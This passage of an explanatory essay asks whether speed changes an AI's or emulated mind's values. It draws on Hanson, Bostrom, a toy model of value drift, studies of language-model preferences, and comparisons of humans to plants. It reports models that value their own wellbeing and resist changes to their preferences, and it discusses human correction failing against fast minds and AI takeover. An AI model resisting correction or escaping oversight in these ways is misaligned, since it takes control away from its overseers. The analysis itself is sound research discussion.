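Another reader distinguished slow messages from scarce ones. A messenger on foot was slow, but he was also expensive and couldn't carry much. For the comparison to work, prehistory would have needed "armies of humans who live only to carry messages across continents". A third reader expected fast minds to write longer letters, as people did when the post was slow. Cannell answered a similar complaint by saying that he had counted both problems, because a higher s makes the delay longer and the capacity smaller. That is true, but engineers can increase capacity by laying more cable, whereas the speed of light limits how far they can reduce the delay.

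Cannell's readers also noted that a fast mind could pause. An emulation that pauses while its letter crosses the Atlantic has no new ideas in the meantime, so it drifts no further from the mind it wrote to. This seems to be a good answer to the whole argument, at least until a rival chooses not to pause.

The table also shows how fast minds would have to run for Cannell's argument to work. At s = 1,000, a message takes four subjective minutes, and a delay that short does not make people grow apart. For the delay to match the Pony Express, s would have to be about 3.5 million. At the speeds engineers could plausibly reach first, fast minds could stay in close touch with each other. They would have much more trouble staying in touch with us, because most of the delay would come from how slowly humans think and respond, rather than from the cable.

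### Descendants who arrive early

Cultures can drift far apart and still agree about what matters most. Spanish and Romanian both grew out of Latin, and a Spaniard and a Romanian who can't understand each other may still want the same things for their children. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote about a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), thinks that values drift too, that they always have, and that AI would only bring forward a change that was coming anyway.

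Hanson set out the argument in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the risks of advanced AI. He argued that humanity's power over the world has grown throughout history, and grew faster with farming and again with industry. Values changed faster whenever power grew faster. People live at least as long as they used to, so more of this change now happens within a single lifetime, and the old have to share the world with younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson quoted a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon worried about machines, and substituted the word "descendants" for the machines. He thought the worry still made just as much sense, and concluded that it had little to do with machines.

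Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, reached the same conclusion from three assumptions: human culture can take very different forms, cultures have changed over the past 100,000 years at roughly the rate that technology and the economy changed, and that rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. Together these imply that our descendants will soon have values unlike ours, perhaps soon enough for us to meet them, and will be stronger than we are. Hanson hoped that they would let older minds retire and live off their investments, but admitted that this was far from certain if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. If cultural change kept pace with thought, s = 100 would produce that much change in a decade.

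In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributed some of the fear of AI to prejudice against "a metal mind" and some to "simply fear of change". A reader of the earlier post objected that his comparison between ordinary descendants and a sudden AI takeover had skipped an important difference, since everyone dies in the takeover.

In his post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson supposes that digital minds would inherit both our reluctance to change things and our admiration for the people who change them. They would then drift about as much as we do for a given amount of economic and social change, but they would "more quickly reach any given cultural distance". He thinks we should accept this, provided the changes are roughly the kind and size that people would have gone through without AI.

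The obvious reply is that the speed makes it dangerous. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson (2025) said he wasn't sure why he should care about clock time when he could count the events that the creatures involved experience. His own 2012 argument gives a reason to care about clock time. Human lifespans are measured in it, so people alive today would have to live with the result, as Harris told Deutsch.

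There is also some doubt about how much human values have changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* summarises an exchange in which Hanson asked the AI researcher Katja Grace whether she feared the speed of change or a new kind of change. She asked whether human values had really changed that much. Hanson said they had, and listed gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology as examples.

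Some of the changes on that list may be in instrumental preferences. A farmer in 1800 wanted eight children partly because the farm needed hands, and a couple in a small flat today might stop at one because of the rent. Both sets of parents could love their children equally. Changes in religion are harder to explain this way. If a man wanted above all to serve God, and his great-granddaughter never thinks about God, they disagree about what is worth wanting for its own sake. So Hanson is probably right that some final values have drifted, but we can't tell from his list how many.

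Hanson's history also weakens the argument that fast thinking leads to fast drift in values. In his account, values changed when technology and wealth did. As in Deutsch's history, people with minds like ours went for thousands of years with little change. If that is right, thinking time doesn't determine how fast values change, and a fast mind left alone for a thousand subjective years might change rather little. Hanson's argument is about an economy of digital minds, which he expects to double every few months or sooner. Growth that fast could change the values of everyone in the economy.

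Some readers of the 2012 comment objected to the word "descendants". One said that we could call a computer virus our child too, but that wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one. Another thought Hanson's argument worked for emulations, which begin with human values, but not for AI systems that somebody has to give values to. These objections are about a mind's starting values, and they would apply even if those values never changed.

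### How far a wandering value gets

A simple model can separate the effect of speed from the other factors that determine how far values drift. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities.

Suppose that a single number records how much the emulated mother cares about her daughter's happiness compared with everything else. Each subjective year, the number moves up or down at random by a typical amount σ. Some of the moves cancel out, so after 100 years the number has typically moved 10σ from where it began, and not 100σ. In general the distance grows with the square root of the number of years. Since a mind gets through s × t subjective years in t years of clock time:

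typical gap = σ × √(s × t)

After one clock year, a mind with s = 100 has drifted ten times as far as a human, and one with s = 1,000,000 has drifted a thousand times as far. Cannell's fast minds would also differ more from one another than from humans. Two isolated minds at s = 100 typically end up about 14σ apart after a year, while each is only about 10σ from a human who started in the same place.

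The square root applies only if the moves are random. If they all push the same way, perhaps because the mother's work keeps rewarding her for caring less, they don't cancel out, and a mind with s = 100 drifts a hundred times as far as a human. If the moves come from events in the outside world, such as a war or a death in the family, they arrive in clock time, so the fast mother drifts no faster than anyone else.

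So far nothing pulls the number back. In practice people have friends who tell them they have grown cold, and a conscience that sometimes says so first. Suppose that some such pull removes a fraction k of the gap every year. Random moves add σ² to the average squared gap each year, and the pull takes away about 2k of whatever the squared gap has become. The gap stops growing when the two balance:

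typical gap = σ / √(2k)

With k at 2 per cent, it levels off at 5σ.

If the pull comes from inside the mind, both the moves and the corrections happen in subjective time, and s disappears from the formula. A mother with s = 1,000 reaches the same plateau, but within weeks instead of most of a lifetime. Her temperament, which the program copies along with everything else, might correct the drift. She could also keep a copy of herself from the first day and consult it every subjective year, which no human can do. Today's language models go further and begin each new conversation from the same weights, so any drift from the last conversation is gone, except for what carries over in saved notes.

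If people do the correcting, they work in clock time while the mind drifts in subjective time. It makes s years' worth of random moves for every year of correction, and the gap levels off at:

typical gap = σ × √(s / 2k)

| Speedup factor (s) | Gap after one clock year, no correction | Final gap, correction from inside | Final gap, correction by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 5σ | 5σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 5σ | 50σ |
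| 1,000 | 32σ | 5σ | 158σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000σ | 5σ | 5,000σ |

Who does the correcting matters more here than how fast the mind thinks. Going from s = 100 to s = 1,000,000 makes the final gap a hundred times wider if people do the correcting, and no wider if the mind does it. To hold a mind with s = 100 to the human gap of 5σ, people would have to correct it a hundred times as strongly in each clock year. Sandberg describes the same effect in machinery, where a regulator that is too slow for what it regulates fails to track it, sometimes disastrously, but nothing changes if both speed up together.

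Hanson's hopes for AI seem to rest partly on the slow kind of correction. Arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares, he suggested that people might have a long period to react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. That period has to be long in clock time, and judging by the table, this kind of correction would probably work much better on slow minds than on fast ones.

The formula treats k as fixed, so it leaves out a weakness of correction from inside. A mind that can change its values can usually also change its mind about protecting them, and a fast mind has more subjective years in which to do so. The mother, for example, could decide in her three-hundredth subjective year that her first-day self was a sentimental fool, and delete the copy.

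Competition could also correct the drift, and it might work as fast as the minds do. In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that markets will shape the cultures of AIs strongly enough to stop them drifting, as long as people don't love AIs so much that they shield them from markets, or fear them so much that they tie them to human culture. Markets might well limit the drift, but they would pull the mother towards whatever earned enough to pay for her computer, rather than back to her old feelings for her daughter. One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would want AI cultures to adapt in this way, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

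## The case that goals depend on how a mind is made, not how fast it runs

The emulated mother loves her daughter because the program copies the brain of a woman who already loved her. A trained AI is not a copy of a brain, so its goals must come from somewhere else. According to a third position in the debate, people who want to predict an AI's goals should look at the process that produced it, because knowing its speed is almost no help.

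On this view, values may or may not drift, but we need some reason to think a fast mind started with human values before we ask whether it would keep them.

### Any intelligence, any goal

The best-known version of this idea is about intelligence rather than speed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that they are like the two axes of a graph, and a designer could in principle build a mind at almost any point on it, including a brilliant one that wants only paper clips. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely.

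In the same paper, Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. A machine that makes paper clips and an AI that wants to cure malaria could both use money and computing power. Either would dislike waiting if it ran at s = 1,000, so we couldn't infer its final goal from its impatience.

An online post called *The domain of orthogonality* argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for a large share of goals if nobody can grasp a moral truth without wanting to act on it. Other critics doubt that intelligence and desire are fully independent, since a drug addict who suddenly became much more intelligent might well stop wanting the drug.

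These objections are much weaker against the claim that speed and goals are independent. A mind that becomes more intelligent understands new things, and understanding something can change what one wants. Greater speed only lets a mind reach the same understanding sooner, so someone can reject Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and still accept the one about speed.

### What a mind's speed is evidence of

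A fact is evidence for one answer over another only if it is more likely when that answer is true. Suppose we want to know whether an AI cares about people for their own sake, and then we learn that it runs at s = 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance a caring AI runs that fast ÷ chance an uncaring AI runs that fast)

Anyone can buy the same chips to run a caring AI or an uncaring one. If one in five of each kind thinks much faster than humans, the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that an AI is that fast doesn't change the odds that it is caring.

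Speed can still be a clue to how a mind was made. Nobody has made an emulation of a person yet, so anything that writes 1,000 tokens a second today is a trained AI, and probably a small one. But once we know how a mind was made, its speed gives us no further clue to its values.

### A small dot on a large map

Yudkowsky asks people to imagine a map of every possible mind. Every human who has lived fits into one dot on it, because humans share the same brain structures and members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. The term "artificial intelligence" covers nearly all the rest of the map. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

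The entry *Mind design space is wide* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, warns against picturing AIs as a strange tribe across the river whose customs we could learn. The answer to most questions about what AIs want may depend on the AI's design. That is a reason to doubt any confident prediction about AIs in general, including the prediction that they would all be hostile.

Speeding up the emulated mother keeps her within the small region of human minds on the map of possible minds. She leaves that region only if her mind gradually becomes nonhuman. The map can mislead, though, because it doesn't show which minds engineers are likely to build. If they only build minds close to human ones, the many other possible minds don't matter much.

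### Four minds compared

Two kinds of mind and two speeds give four cases. This is roughly what each position predicts for them:

| Mind | Fast minds keep their values | Extra thinking brings drift | Goals depend on how a mind is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, s = 1 | Human values | Human values, changing at the usual pace | Human values |
| Emulation, s = 1,000 | The same human values, revised sooner | Human at first, then up to a thousand years of change in one | Human at first, because the program copies a human |
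| Trained AI, s = 1 | Whatever values it started with | Its starting values, drifting if it keeps its memories | Whatever its training produced, human or not |
| Trained AI, s = 1,000 | The same as the slow version | Its starting values, drifting faster by the clock | The same as the slow version |

The case for "same values, only faster" is strongest for the fast emulation. All three positions agree about roughly its first hour of clock time and disagree only about what happens after many subjective years. For a trained AI, the first column is reassuring only if the slow version has decent goals, and Deutsch didn't intend his claim that AI starts from our culture to apply to today's systems.

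The drift and origin positions are compatible, and the random-drift model gives a rough way to compare their importance. Suppose a trained AI starts at a distance D from human values. An emulation that drifts at random, with nothing to pull it back, typically gets equally far from its starting point after

t = D² / (σ² × s)

years of clock time. If D is 100σ, that takes 10,000 years at human speed, ten years at s = 1,000 and under four days at s = 1,000,000. Origin would matter more at first and speed might matter more later. The emulation would probably have wandered off in some other direction, though, so it would be no more like the trained AI than before. Nobody has measured D or σ, and the sum only shows which quantities the argument turns on.

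One complaint about comparisons based on speed is that they suggest AI will be "human-but-faster", with our motives and our way of categorizing the world. This seems fair. People who explain AI risk like to start from speed because everybody can imagine having more time to think, but people usually imagine themselves with that time. Still, AIs of almost any design could have a speed advantage, so assuming one is safer than most assumptions about what AIs could do, though we can't infer from it what they would want to do.

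Slowing a mind down would not change its goals. Suppose a trained AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human (s = 1,000) wants to turn everything into paper clips, and its owners slow it down to human speed. They gain valuable time to stop it, but the AI still wants paper clips. It will make the same decisions, though one that took eleven seconds will now take about three hours.

### Reasons to expect familiar values

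If a mind's goals depend on how it is made, the way today's AI is made gives some grounds for hope. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing. To continue a widow's letter convincingly, the model needs some grasp of what widows miss. People have also spent centuries writing down what they mean by kindness, duty and justice, so a model can learn these ideas without copying the brain circuits behind them. A language model therefore starts much closer to human minds than a random point on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds.

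But understanding a value is different from having it. The same training also teaches a model how a con man would write to the widow. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to make the model behave as they want, and this also affects the values it acts on.

A second reason for hope, which doesn't depend on human writing, is Scott Aaronson's suggestion that some moral rules might be the same for everyone. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks all thriving civilizations might come to agree on the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, just as they would agree that 5 is a prime number. Faggella, the podcast's host, expected a future AGI's values to be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail. In a comment under the post, he called the Golden Rule mostly "a mammalian thing", though he hoped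 Aaronson was right.

Aaronson said he wasn't confident of this and only wanted to raise the possibility. One of his readers replied that anyone who opens a newspaper can see that humans don't agree on the Golden Rule either. That objection isn't decisive, because people break rules they believe in, and a society that followed none of them might not last. A bigger problem is that the Golden Rule doesn't settle who counts as "others". Many thriving societies have applied it to fellow citizens while keeping slaves, and a society of AIs could apply it only to other AIs.

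The argument from competition has a similar gap. Human kindness presumably evolved under fierce competition, because groups whose members help one another tend to beat groups whose members don't. AIs competing with one another might likewise benefit from trust, reputation and fair dealing, and end up with something we would recognise as morality. Hanson hoped that markets would keep AI cultures from drifting, and this argument also gives a reason why their values might resemble ours.

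The objection is that none of this need extend to humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be lifeless. Cooperation can also stop being useful. If an AI deals honestly with people only because it needs them to run the power stations, it may stop once it has robots to do the job. A friend would still care about people after no longer needing them, because their welfare is a final value for the friend, while the AI's honesty is only an instrumental preference.

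Speed might still affect which values a new kind of mind develops. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't stop at every open till to work out whether they would get away with it, and a habit of honesty saves them the thinking. A mind with s = 1,000 has time to work this out each time, so competition among fast minds might not favour the habit. But this gives no reason to expect that a mind that already values honesty would stop valuing it when sped up.

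### What language models appear to value

Researchers can test some of this by questioning trained AIs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which they would prefer, and required an answer of only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the descriptions.

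They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average score m and a variance v, which allows for wavering. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((mₓ − mᵧ) / √(vₓ + vᵧ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a given point. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 times in 100. If the choices were random, no set of scores would predict them well.

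The scores predicted the choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with that model's highest score more than 60 per cent of the time.

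Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have asked for. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different companies had more similar preferences than smaller ones did. They suspected that this was because the models had learned from much the same text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training text.

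### How solid the preferences are

Three studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that such scores measure anything as settled as a person's values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices of this kind while writing something, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the median shift in the exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that valued one life in one region as much as two in another when writing news would value it as much as about five when writing a Reddit post. So the ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives may apply only when GPT-4o answers questions outside any such task.

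Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a different test. They wrote better and worse versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list to make seven-step ladders. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. A model that would choose a moderately effective drug over a new park should also choose the cure over the park. Across 100 ladders and 30 fixed alternatives, the models kept to the right order all the way up only 59.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent.

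This is a harsh test because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. The choices did generally rise with the steps. But the models could tell which steps were better. When Ajayi and colleagues showed them two steps from the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97 per cent of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, though the GPT-5.4 models did better when they could reason first. The worst topics included religion and personal freedom, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in what they read, in which case the incoherence also comes from training.

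A person who badly wants something will usually work harder to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do the same. They first scored how much each of seven models preferred different outcomes, and these scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing tasks, framed as competitions in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know what was at stake preferred work done for a favourite outcome to work done for a disliked one 51.2 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

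The models were able to write better, and urging them to do their best produced the winning entry 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse work when the prize was a harmful cause, winning 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models' work seems to have been affected by values deliberately trained into them, but not by the rankings that nobody intended.

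How researchers ask about preferences may also matter. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. The preferences that best explained those choices predicted the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. These studies make it hard to infer a model's final values from a questionnaire. Still, the answers form a fairly stable pattern, and researchers have begun to trace where it comes from.

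### Following the values back to the training

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of AI models' values with people's. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey, using ten scales that included tradition, security and benevolence. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. The models classed as closed were on average 0.98 units from the human average, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between people. The human group they most often resembled was keen on excitement, power and independence, and made up about a tenth of the people surveyed.

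The scales limit how strongly that result supports the idea of alien minds, because they come from research on humans. Even a paper-clip maximizer would get a score for tradition. The models gave an unusual mixture of human answers, and this method could not reveal a desire that no human has.

Training a raw model to follow instructions always changed its values, but the direction of the change depended on the developer's method. This is the more useful finding for the origin argument. Alibaba's training moved its Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, while Meta's training moved its early Llama models well off to one side. Zhang and colleagues also found that values changed from one version of a model to the next.

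Comparing finished models can't show which part of the training made them differ, so Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same models on two different datasets. The drift in the title happens during training, not while a finished model thinks. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration.

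A small Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer, with most of the change occurring in the first tenth of the training. When trained on Alpaca instead, the same model hardly became more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues thought the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the WildChat conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. A later stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little because both answers in a pair tended to express the same values.

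Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and made eleven sets of training examples, in which one group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. They scored each trained model by

agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

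If the models had copied the mixture, a set with 70 per cent Democratic answers would have produced an agreement score of 0.7. When the models answered directly, they tended to exaggerate whichever side was in the majority. The preference also spread, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered.

Liu and colleagues then trained smaller models on the output of some of these models, a process called distillation. The smaller models picked up the larger ones' leanings even when the training data contained no explicit questions of opinion. Tracing the source of a distilled model's values may therefore require looking at how the larger model was trained.

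The experiments by Bhatia and Liu are the best evidence here for the origin position, because the researchers changed the training material and the models' values changed with it. The experiments cover only the later stages of training, so they don't test Mazeika's suspicion about the text used first. They also measure opinions on public questions rather than final values. A model's view of immigration could rest on a deeper concern for people or on no deeper value.

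None of these studies varied speed. A simple, direct test would be to give the 500 outcomes to one model at normal speed and again in a fast mode like Anthropic's. If the computational argument is right, the model's preferences should be the same both times, apart from the usual randomness. Comparing different models that run at different speeds would be much less informative. Faster models are often smaller and trained differently, and Mazeika's results varied with model size, so values could correlate clearly with speed even if speed had no effect on them.

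## Would a fast mind see people as people see plants?

If speed and goals are independent, knowing that a mind thinks 10,000 times faster than we do doesn't help us predict whether it would be kind to us. Many people find this hard to accept because they imagine how we would look to such a mind. We would hardly seem to move, much like the plants that people eat, mow and cut for decoration. James Lovelock and Andrew Critch both compared people to plants for this reason, though Lovelock found the comparison comforting and Critch used it to explain how everyone might die.

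### Kew Gardens or carbon atoms

Lovelock, in *Novacene* (2019), predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would evolve from today's AI systems and think 10,000 times faster than humans. In *James Lovelock*, a Science Focus interview on the eve of his hundredth birthday, he agreed that they would look at us as we look at plants. He thought this was good news because "plants are desirable things". Somebody had asked him how anyone could be interested in a life form 10,000 times slower than themselves, and he wondered why, in that case, people go to Kew Gardens, the botanic gardens in London.

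Lovelock also thought cyborgs would need us. They would have nowhere better to live than the Earth, the sun is slowly getting hotter, and all living things help to keep the planet cool. So he expected cooperation instead of war.

The book is less reassuring than the interview. In an extract published in Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), Lovelock writes that cyborg scientists "may well exhibit collections of live humans" and that negotiations between humans and cyborgs are almost impossible to imagine. He writes that we would have no more control over them than a pet has over its owner. Euronews (2019) called his conclusions "at once optimistic and deeply disturbing".

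Critch started from the same picture in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022). He had spent about twelve years trying to persuade people that AI could wipe out humanity, and they kept asking him for a story of how it would happen. Whenever he told one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular scenario and stopped worrying. So he began asking them to imagine AI spending a year making decisions ten million times faster than people, surrounded by "plant-like or rock-like" humans it could take apart for fuel or carbon. He thought a digital civilization could easily end up with no humans left, since ours shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects.

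Critch told a reader that he had tried this comparison on around 30 people. He showed about 15 of them a slow-motion film of people waiting on a station platform and described it to the rest. Everyone seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the film seemed to spend much longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. Critch judged the reactions himself and didn't explain how he chose who saw the film. Even a careful version of this trial would only show that the comparison is persuasive. One reader asked whether it also made people's beliefs more accurate.

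Critch's readers also questioned whether the film slowed people down 100 times, as stated. One reader pointed out that the photographer, Adam Magyar, shot it at 1,300 frames a second, which gives a slowdown of only 26 times if the film plays at 50 frames a second. At 100 times, the train in a two-minute clip would have to stop in 1.2 seconds. The true figure is probably between the two. According to Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), one complete film in the series lasts almost eleven minutes and shows about a dozen seconds of real time, a slowdown of about 55 times.

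None of these figures is close to ten million. Also, slowing the film did not make the people in it look like plants to everyone. The writer in Nautilus noticed creases around mouths and two men laughing at a joke, and thought the slowness made these moments meaningful.

### How slow is a plant?

A speedup factor compares two minds that do the same thinking at different speeds. Plants do none of the thinking that people do, so no speedup factor can describe the difference between a person and a plant. This applies to Lovelock's claim, in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that our thinking is 10,000 times faster than that of plants.

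It is possible to compare movements, though the answer depends on which one we choose. A young sunflower takes about twelve hours to follow the sun across the sky, and a person can turn round in four seconds. That gives a ratio of roughly 10,000, which agrees with Lovelock. An ordinary walking pace of 1.35 metres a second gives a different picture:

| Speedup factor (s) | Distance a walker covers in subjective time | Subjective length of a five-second sentence |
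|---|---|---|
| 55 (about the speed of the film) | 2.5 cm a second | 4.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.4 mm a second | 83 minutes |
| 10,000 | 8 mm a minute | 14 hours |
| 10,000,000 | 12 mm a day | 19 months |

At the thinking speed Critch describes, someone walking to the shops would seem to move about as fast as a young sunflower grows. Critch is right that people would look this slow to the fast mind, but so would everything else, including its own robots, lorries and cranes. Several of his readers objected that thinking faster doesn't make motors run faster. Moving a machine 100 times as fast takes about 10,000 times the energy, because a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed.

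This undermines the comparison. Plants are slow compared with us and many of the things we care about. To a fast mind, every physical thing would be slow, including whatever it used as hands, so it would be a mistake for it to assume that slow things are unimportant.

### What else separates people from plants

People's treatment of plants doesn't show how slowness alone affects the way a being is treated, because plants differ from people in many other ways. They don't have brains, can't object to what we do to them and don't make promises. They have never spoken to us, taught us or brought us up. Any of these differences could explain why people feel free to cut down a hedge.

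We can test the comparison by removing the difference in speed. In a time-lapse film, a bean plant's stem swings round in search of a pole and looks surprisingly purposeful. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) suggests that a plant filmed this way might seem to want sunlight. But the plant still can't tell anyone where it would rather grow. If a fast mind recorded people and played the film back at a suitable speed, by contrast, it would see them arguing with each other and singing to their babies.

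Some plants move fast enough for people to see without a camera. Morewedge and colleagues asked volunteers to rate living things and a rock on how fast they moved and whether they appeared to have a mind, using a scale of 0 to 115. Venus flytraps, which snap shut on insects, scored 32 for mind, much closer to sunflowers (11) than to humans (108). The flytrap's faster movement may have raised its score, although catching insects probably helped too.

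People also treat plants in very different ways, depending on what they want from them. The same person may water an orchid, pull up a dandelion and eat a lettuce in one afternoon, though all three are slow. Lovelock used the botanic garden for his comparison and Critch the biofuel plant, and both accurately describe how people behave.

Lovelock's climate argument is about what cyborgs would want from us, and it is weaker for people than for plants. He said that plants must stay because something has to turn sunlight into food, whereas our contribution is more "on the intelligence level", and the cyborgs would be more intelligent than we are. He also expected them to be able to put up mirrors to reflect the sun's heat. Once they had done that, the need to keep the planet cool would give them little reason to keep us. He wrote that they would need us "initially at least".

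Critch's argument has a similar gap. It doesn't explain why a mind that could take people apart for carbon would do so, when there are easier sources that don't move around. One of his readers thought a superintelligence might be more interested in us as the only beings that had ever created one. That might be wishful, but neither guess has much to do with our speed. Critch accepted that speed "isn't sufficient" and isn't the only thing that matters.

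### People who answer slowly

A better test would keep the person and change only the speed. Something close to this happens when somebody talks with a person who can't speak and who uses a device to choose words or letters. *Telling tales*, a paper on these devices, gives their usual speed as 2 to 10 words a minute, or up to 18 with word prediction, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. At ten words a minute, the listener waits about as long for each sentence as a mind with s = 15 would wait for an ordinary speaker.

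People who use communication devices think as quickly as anyone else, but their words take longer to arrive. Some listeners are good at waiting. *A qualitative evidence synthesis of the experiences and perspectives of communicating using augmentative and alternative communication* reviews interviews and similar research. In it, one woman described telephone operators who were courteous and treated the call as a team effort. Other users said that people lost patience while they wrote a message, or got bored listening to the device. Neither response resembles how people treat plants, because even the bored listeners knew they were with a person and were being rude.

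Psychologists have also tested whether things seem to have less of a mind when they move slowly. Morewedge and colleagues showed 63 students films of robots, cartoon shapes and toy figures at different speeds. The slow versions ran at 7 to 45 per cent of a roughly human pace, and the fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times that pace. The students thought the figures were more conscious, intelligent and deliberate when they moved at about human speed than when they moved slower or faster.

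In another of their experiments, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street eating a car, a bicycle and a stop sign. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the cartoon people behind it moved faster, slower or at the same pace. It seemed to the students to have the most mind when it matched the people's pace, so their judgments depended on its speed relative to the people's. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that we look for minds where doing so helps us predict behaviour. Guessing something's motives is of little use if it is too slow to trouble us or too fast for us to escape.

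This is probably the best evidence for the plant comparison, because the blob was the same in every film. The same reasoning might lead a fast mind to ignore us. The effect also appeared when the students watched real people walk down a street at half speed or one and a half times normal speed, but later research suggests a different explanation for that result.

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, reused the street videos but asked about bad qualities as well as good ones. If slow walkers seem to have less mind, they should seem less capable of scheming as well as less capable of planning. In a first study with 51 students, the ratings on a seven-point scale came out like this:

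| Average rating | Slow walker | Normal walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good qualities, such as planning and warmth | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Bad qualities, such as deceptiveness and irritability | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Consciousness alone | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |

The slow walkers seemed nastier, but almost exactly as conscious as everyone else. A second study with 96 students found the same pattern for thoughts and feelings, and how much the students liked each walker overall accounted for it. People don't think of plants as irritable, so the students were still judging the slow walkers as people, if a little unfairly.

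Slow-motion film can even make people seem to act more deliberately. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, using footage of a real murder and violent tackles in American football. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the person had acted on purpose, partly because he seemed to have had more time to think. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, the effect shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers told viewers how much time had actually passed.

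Studies of how slow motion affects football referees have mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees chose harsher punishments after seeing slow-motion clips, especially for hard tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found that playback speed made no significant difference to how deliberate a foul seemed to elite officials. Their training may keep them from reading more intent into slow motion. If so, a fast mind with long experience of humans might also learn to judge them properly.

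All these experiments used human observers and small differences in speed, and most varied the speed of a body's movements rather than the speed of a mind. We can't infer from them what a trained AI would feel, if anything, at s = 10,000. They do show that slowness has rather small effects on how people see other people, and that these effects vary in direction.

The difference in speed could be larger. If the emulated mother runs at s = 1,000 and her daughter takes a minute to answer a question, the mother waits nearly seventeen hours. She might be cross or worried, or might have forgotten why she asked, but she remembers her daughter learning to talk and has no reason to start seeing her as a plant. If she had to wait years for each reply, her love might fade, as it might during any long separation.

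### Ten clever people, a dog and a bear

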